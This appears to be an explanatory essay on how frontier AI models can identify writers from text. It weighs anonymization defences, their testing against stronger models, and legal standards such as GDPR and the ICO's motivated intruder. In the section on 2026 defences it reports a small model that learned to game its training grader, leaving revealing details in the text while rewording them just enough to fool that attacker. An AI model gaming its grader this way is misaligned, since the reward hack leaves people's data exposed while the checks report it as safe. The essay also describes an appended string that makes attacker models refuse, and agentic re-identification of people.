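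In theory, with poly(k) set to 1 and logarithms taken to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the attacker's work from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. If the work grew as 2ⁿ, it would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Increasing n therefore adds far less security against the new algorithm than against an exponential attack.

These numbers don't include the factors that make the attack impractical against the actual standards. CIRG estimates that, even on assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are already far from feasible. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by increasing k. For now, the new algorithm does not reduce the standards' estimated security.

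The result does reduce confidence in structured lattices. According to a Reuters report quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson first wrote that the structured problems no longer counted as hard for quantum computers. After seeing the paper, he added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the resources that a larger k requires.

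Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, or to attack unstructured lattices with quantum computers. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

An assumption can be false without any practical effect so far. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a well-known type of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possible solution unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

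CIRG advises organisations to keep moving to the post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It recommends the highest security level that each application can support, hybrids based on different kinds of mathematics, and systems that allow quick replacement. It also calls on standards bodies to approve more varied alternatives, even if these are somewhat less efficient.

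On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It told organisations to accelerate the transition aggressively. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring older schemes, only about five weeks after publishing the previous one.

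The new urgency probably comes more from findings that remain secret. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The offices did not name the affected schemes and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda infers from the algorithms the NSA still accepts that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Soghoian points out that NIST's expression of confidence appears to cover only the published lattice work. If Valsorda is right, some messages that have already been recorded may become readable earlier than their senders planned for, and no upgrade can protect those copies.

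### Writing has no key to lengthen

Cryptographers believe that a well-encrypted message is hard to decipher on average, because the sender picks the key at random and very few keys are weak. People do not pick their dialect, job or favourite phrases at random to make themselves hard to recognise. Nor has anyone identified a hard problem that a model would have to solve to infer a person's traits from their writing. There is little reason to expect one, since an AI agent has already worked out the names of most of a group of forum users for a few dollars each. Models do fail with writers they have little data on, but training a model on more of those people's writing can remove that protection.

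Like published statistics, a blog post has no key that separates its intended readers from the observers the blogger fears. The blogger can only gain a safety margin by leaving out details, which makes the post less informative for everyone, and nobody can say how many omissions would double an observer's work.

Nobody can take back published text either, so it resembles an encrypted message that an eavesdropper has already stored. So do the anonymous conference reviews from 2020, which their recipients could keep until a model could identify many of the reviewers.

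Some of cryptography's practices are useful even when security doesn't rest on a computationally hard problem. A conference that promises reviewers anonymity could first state which adversary it has in mind, such as an author with the full review, a commercial model with web search, and $100 to spend. It could also state how long the promise must last. If a junior reviewer might need protection from a senior author for 20 years, a test against this year's models covers only the beginning of that period.

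The conference could then invite people to try to break the anonymity, although this is harder to arrange than an attack on a cipher. Anyone can generate new HAWK-256 keys and attack them without harming anybody. Because all such keys come from the same random process, success against the test keys predicts success against others. An anonymity test would need reviewers who agree to be unmasked, and testing well-published volunteers would reveal little about the risk to a first-year student.

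Finally, the conference could decide in advance what to do if the attackers succeed too often. It might replace free text with a form that has a few fixed answers, or let only the editors read the full review. Like switching to a new cipher, either change would protect only future reviews. But a cryptographer who loses 20 bits of margin can often add them back with a longer key. The conference would have to give authors less feedback, and it wouldn't know how much less would be enough to protect the reviews for 20 years.

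## How do testers and laws choose the observer to check against?

A conference has no proof of how much its reviewers should leave out, so it has to run tests. Because nobody can test a text against every possible reader, testers pick a *stand-in observer*, a real person, model or legal fiction that represents all the observers they fear. Researchers who build privacy tools mostly pick a language model, while lawmakers and regulators describe what a person could reasonably do.

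### Rewriting until a model stops guessing

Older anonymization tools mask names, places and dates, and researchers used to score them by the share of revealing passages they caught. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now. A tool that masks one of these clues scores about 50%, although the other clue still reveals the writer's age. The paper proposes asking a strong language model to infer the age and giving the tool credit only if the model fails.

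Their own method, *adversarial anonymization*, uses this test to guide the rewriting. The user chooses which attributes to hide, and two models take turns:

1. An inference model reads the text, tries to infer each attribute and explains which clues it used.
2. A rewriting model receives the text and these explanations, and removes the clues or makes them vaguer.
3. The inference model reads the new version, without seeing the old one, and tries again.

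The loop ends when the inference model can't infer any of the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds. In one example, the first round removed direct references to the writer's sex, but the model still guessed it from subtler wording. After a second round, the model could no longer infer it with any certainty.

Staab and colleagues tried this on 426 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original texts and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked them. After five rounds of the loop, with GPT-4 in both roles, it inferred 41.6%. When GPT-4 rewrote the texts without the explanations, five rounds hid less than two rounds of the full loop.

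Some of the remaining 41.6% may come from guesses based on the text's topic rather than its details. A person who discusses shades of lipstick is more likely to be a woman, so a model can guess her sex correctly even after the loop has removed every mention of it. The loop also hid precise facts better than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 inferred 46.1% of countries but only 1.3% of cities.

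A more serious problem is that GPT-4 found the clues, removed them and then graded the result. If it missed a clue at the start, it would probably miss it again when grading. To check for this, Staab and colleagues had other models grade the same texts. GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model inferred less, so using them as graders would have made the texts look safer than they were. Claude 3 Opus and a larger Llama model agreed with GPT-4 for four rounds, but in the fifth GPT-4 rated its own work about four percentage points too favourably.

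None of these graders was clearly stronger than GPT-4. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that passing their test doesn't guarantee anonymity against an adversary who is more capable or has more background knowledge.

### Were the defences of 2026 tested on stronger models?

Anyone who uses a commercial model to anonymize a private text has to show that text to the company that runs it. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) avoid this by training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to infer, rewrite and judge on the user's own computer. They tested this model against GLM-5, a much stronger model. GLM-5's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 19.5% on synthetic comments, and from 78.1% to 33.2% on harder texts that reveal facts only through context. The rewritten texts also lost much of their meaning, scoring 0.42 and 0.36 for keeping it on a scale where the original text scores 1.

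One of their training experiments shows why the stronger grader matters. When they penalised the small model only for its attacker's correct guesses, it learned to leave revealing details in the text and reword them just enough to mislead that attacker. GLM-5 still inferred 43.0% of the attributes in the harder texts, compared with 37.7% under the standard training, which penalised every confident guess, right or wrong. A tester who relied on the small attacker alone would probably have missed the remaining leaks.

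Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. They rewrite the text and append a short string that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer. On several small open models, this reduced the attacker's accuracy from around 50% to below 5%. To find a suitable string, they need the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, which they could not get from the commercial models they tested. The string also worked on some related open models they hadn't used in the search, but an attacker who notices it could delete it before asking.

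Against commercial models, Yan and colleagues could use only rewriting. After GPT-3.5 rewrote a set of synthetic comments, a GPT-3.5 attacker inferred 26.9% of the attributes and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred 33.9%, though the two had done about equally well on the original comments. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, Gemini inferred 23.8%, slightly less than GPT-3.5. A stronger attacker therefore doesn't always infer more, and the quality of the rewriting also matters.

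*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of most tools, which also remove facts the writer wants to share. Its method first identifies what the writer is trying to say, then keeps the details that serve that purpose. The reader's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 35.3% on one set of Reddit-style texts and from 60.7% to 41.0% on another. Results were similar with four different models doing the rewriting, which is useful to someone choosing a tool but doesn't show how a stronger reader would do.

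Some testers still use an old attacker. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (September 2026) reports that its method let an attacker infer less than any other method it compared. The attacker was GPT-4, as in the 2024 experiments. Keeping the same attacker makes results comparable across papers, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison gives little evidence of what a reader could infer in late 2026.

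### Hiding a name from an agent with web search

An observer with a search engine can use details that no list of standard attributes includes. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used 53 of the interviews Anthropic had published about how professionals use AI. They chose these because an AI agent had already found a credible match for each interviewee.

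In their method, a model with web search first reads an interview and lists the details that could identify the interviewee. The method adds these details to the eight attributes that Staab and colleagues hide, then runs the same kind of loop to find the passages that need changing. A model writes several replacements for those passages, and the system picks the one that reveals least, breaking ties in favor of the one that keeps the most useful content.

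Three agents with web search then tried to name the interviewees. The last column shows how many links a judge could still recover between a fact about the interviewee and something that person said. GPT-4.1 did the rewriting in the three middle rows.

| Method | Named by GPT-5.1 | Named by GPT-5.4-mini | Named by Gemini 3 Flash | Links kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which masks names and other identifiers | 26 of 53 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
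| Staab and colleagues' loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| Li and colleagues, eight standard attributes | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| Li and colleagues, with details chosen for each interview | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| Random word replacement with differential privacy, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

With the eight standard attributes, the new method protected people about as well as the older loop. Most of the improvement came from choosing what to hide for each person. The method in the last row has a formal guarantee and no attacks on it succeeded, but it leaves nothing for a researcher to use.

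Li and colleagues also tried anonymizing the text with a single request to a chatbot, as an ordinary user might. The agents still named 11 to 18 people after a short request, and 23 to 33 after a long one that also specified what to preserve.

The attackers in this study are better chosen than in most. In one variant, DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the details to hide, so none of the three attackers had helped to design the defence, and they still named at most seven people. GPT-5.4-mini named more people overall than GPT-5.1, so testers can't rely on a model's name to pick the strongest attacker. But with only 53 interviews, an agent that names nobody could still have a true success rate of about 5%. Li and colleagues don't claim that their method protects against future models.

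### Does an AI rewrite hide the writer?

The agents in that study searched for facts, but the newest models can also recognise a writer from a single text. To test whether paraphrasing prevents this, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, rewrite texts to make their style less identifiable without changing their meaning. Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to name the writers.

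Paraphrasing had the largest effect on 398 private peer reviews that four of the paper's authors and two doctoral students had contributed. The models named the reviewer for about 41% of the originals and about 15% of the rewritten versions. On Reddit, Opus's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. Accuracy on research papers fell only slightly, from 34.7% to 31.4%, presumably because a paraphrase keeps the topic, the argument and the references.

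Paraphrasing did least to protect writers whom Opus rated very familiar, although they most need protection from a model. Of their 34 stories, Opus attributed 32 correctly before paraphrasing and 27.5 afterwards, averaged over two paraphrased versions.

The test probably overstates how well paraphrasing hides a writer's identity, because the attackers did not include Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study. But Argon rewrote each text without being told which clues had identified the writer, so paraphrasing might work better with that information. Nobody has yet made both improvements by running the full loop with Fable 5.2 as the inference model. The private reviews also came from only six people, so the fall to 15% may not hold for reviewers in general.

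Reviewers may be harder to identify when AI writes more of their review. A detector labelled 770 of 1,559 recent public reviews as AI-generated, and the models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of these. Some of those reviewers may have been hard to identify anyway. A conference also presumably wants its reviewers' own judgement, which a review written mostly by AI may not contain.

Many people already have AI models polish their writing for reasons unrelated to privacy. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured how this affects how well classifiers infer a writer's personal traits. They had three models polish texts by people whose traits they knew from questionnaires and other records, then applied classifiers trained on unedited writing. The classifiers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from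 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average.

That looks small until one subtracts what a random guess would score:

| Trait | Original text | Polished text | Random guess | Share of the advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Polishing removed nearly all of the classifiers' advantage for age, but well under half of it for political affiliation and gender. A classifier trained on polished texts might regain some of the lost advantage by learning which clues survive. Polishing also made the classifiers more likely to take writers for older people, men and Democrats, even when the writers were Republicans. Someone whose traits are harder to infer correctly may still be harmed by a wrong inference.

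### How long does a passed test last?

A text that passes today's test will face cheaper attackers next year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that trend applied to unmasking someone from their posts, which now costs up to $4 per person, the cost after t years would be $4 / 13ᵗ:

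| | Cost per person | People an attacker can try for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $4 | 250 |
| After one year | 31 cents | 3,250 |
| After two years | 2 cents | about 42,000 |

The same trend limits how long a text stays safe if its only protection is that an attack is expensive. Suppose an inference costs $1,000 today and nobody would pay more than $1 for it. If the price falls 13-fold a year, it reaches $1 in about 2.7 years (log 1,000 divided by log 13).

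The trend may not apply equally to every attack. It is a trend in the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance, but recognising a writer from memory also depends on how much a model has learned about obscure people. Cheap models may lag at this, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did with the conference reviews. Attacks that use web search also incur search fees, which may fall more slowly than model prices.

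In another respect, the calculation is too optimistic because it covers only inferences that some model can already make. A new model can make inferences that its predecessors could not at any price. For example, a cost curve would not have predicted Fable 5.2's jump in accuracy on Reddit comments.

A tester can partly allow for stronger future attackers by giving today's attacker advantages that most real attackers don't have yet. These might include the highest reasoning setting, web search, other writing by the person it is trying to identify, and a short list of candidates that includes the right one. If the attacker still fails, the result should hold for longer than one from a single attempt with default settings, although nobody can say how much longer. The tester should also publish the date, the model, its settings and the budget, so that readers can judge when the result is out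 of date.

### Europe's legal test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. The law's duties, including the duty to tell people who receives their data, therefore apply only if the stand-in observer could identify the person.

Recital 26, a passage in the law's preamble that guides its interpretation, describes this observer. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used", either by the organisation that holds the data or by someone else. Relevant factors include the cost and time of identification, the technology available at the time, and technological developments. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about the internet addresses of people who visited German government websites, the EU Court of Justice excluded illegal means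 and those that take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

The recital thus defines the observer largely by how much it would have to spend. A frontier model very probably counts under that test, because anyone can buy access, an attempt costs a few dollars at most, and the models rarely refuse. In Desai and colleagues' tests, even the two models that refused most often did so for under 2% of documents. If a commercial model can restore many of the usernames that a forum has removed from its comments, the forum can therefore hardly call those comments anonymous.

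The outcome is less clear when identification succeeds for some people and fails for others. A forum, for example, has regular contributors, whom a model often recognises, and people who have posted once. The recital does not give a percentage above which a risk stops being insignificant, and the forum's operators would have trouble separating the two groups without running the attack themselves.

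The reference to technological developments also raises the question of how far ahead to look. *Opinion 4/2007*, from Europe's data protection authorities, advises an organisation planning to keep data for ten years to consider whether someone could identify the people in the data in the ninth year. This is sensible advice for a slowly changing technology. But if costs fell 13-fold a year, they would fall by a factor of about ten billion in nine years, and nobody can forecast what an attacker could do then.

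### Personal data for one holder and not for another

The Court of Justice made the role of the observer more explicit in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them comments would go to Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, sided with them, and the dispute went to court.

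The Court held that comments expressing a person's opinions relate to that person, but that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who has them. Whether Deloitte held personal data depended on whether it could reasonably identify the commenters, for instance by cross-checking with other information. The SRB's duty to inform people depended instead on whether the SRB itself could identify the commenters when it collected the comments. Since the SRB knew who they were, it should have named Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

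The same file can therefore be personal data in one office and anonymous in another. Its legal status can also change without any change to the file. For example, Deloitte received free text, so if a model could recognise the commenters from their writing, Deloitte's lack of the list of codes would no longer protect them.

Frontier models may also make this distinction less useful for text. The distinction works well when one organisation holds a key and another doesn't. But if a model can name the writer without a key, every organisation that can rent the model has much the same ability to identify writers. Organisations would then differ mainly in what other information they hold about the same people.

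The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would write a holder-by-holder test into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the EDPS objected that this went beyond the Court's rulings and would narrow the protection. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the change.

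The sentence about later recipients matters most for boundaries. A company with no interest in identifying anyone could treat comments as non-personal, even if it expected to pass them to a firm with a capable model. It would be assuming itself as the observer, although the risk comes from the recipient.

### The motivated intruder

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to imagine a *motivated intruder*, a person who starts without prior knowledge but wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who could know more, but is not a hacker and does not commit burglary. The ICO sets the standard above an inexpert member of the public but below someone with a great deal of specialist expertise, analytical power or prior knowledge.

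Frontier models make it hard to keep the intruder between these limits. A subscription now gives an inexpert person a good deal of analytical power. The intruder may also know nothing about the writer while using a model that has learned from years of the writer's posts. An organisation that asks an employee to spend an afternoon with a search engine would miss both the model's analytical power and its knowledge of the writer. The sensible reading is that a reasonably competent person with internet access uses the best model on sale, and the description of the intruder doesn't rule this out.

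Unlike a laboratory test against GPT-4, this kind of description keeps up with technology, because the motivated intruder becomes more capable whenever the public's tools improve. To apply it, though, an organisation has to turn it into an actual test with a particular model and budget, and the result becomes outdated, as with any other test.

### Restricting what people do with an inference

Since any stand-in observer can turn out to be too weak, a law can instead restrict how people use what they infer. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers to use genetic information when they set premiums or decide whom to cover, and forbids employers to use it when they hire, dismiss or promote people. Genetic information includes relatives' test results and illnesses, so the law protects people who have disclosed nothing about themselves. A manager who accidentally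 overhears that an employee's mother has a hereditary disease has not broken the law, but may not act on the information.

Such a rule does not weaken as observers become more capable. A manager may learn more from a better model, but is still banned from using genetic information. The rule is therefore a better answer than rewriting is for people like Anna, and for anyone about whom models already have a lot of information.

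But the rule covers only the uses and types of information it names. The 2008 act does not cover life insurance, for example, and a model that predicts the same disease from someone's shopping or writing probably does not use genetic information as the act defines it. Someone also has to prove that the forbidden information influenced a decision, which is difficult if an employer can give another plausible reason.

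For some people, the harm begins as soon as an observer learns who they are. An abusive former partner who recognises a pseudonymous blogger won't consider which uses of that knowledge are lawful. A conference can't easily stop a rejected author from holding a grudge against a reviewer whom a model has identified. These people still need a limit on what their outputs reveal.
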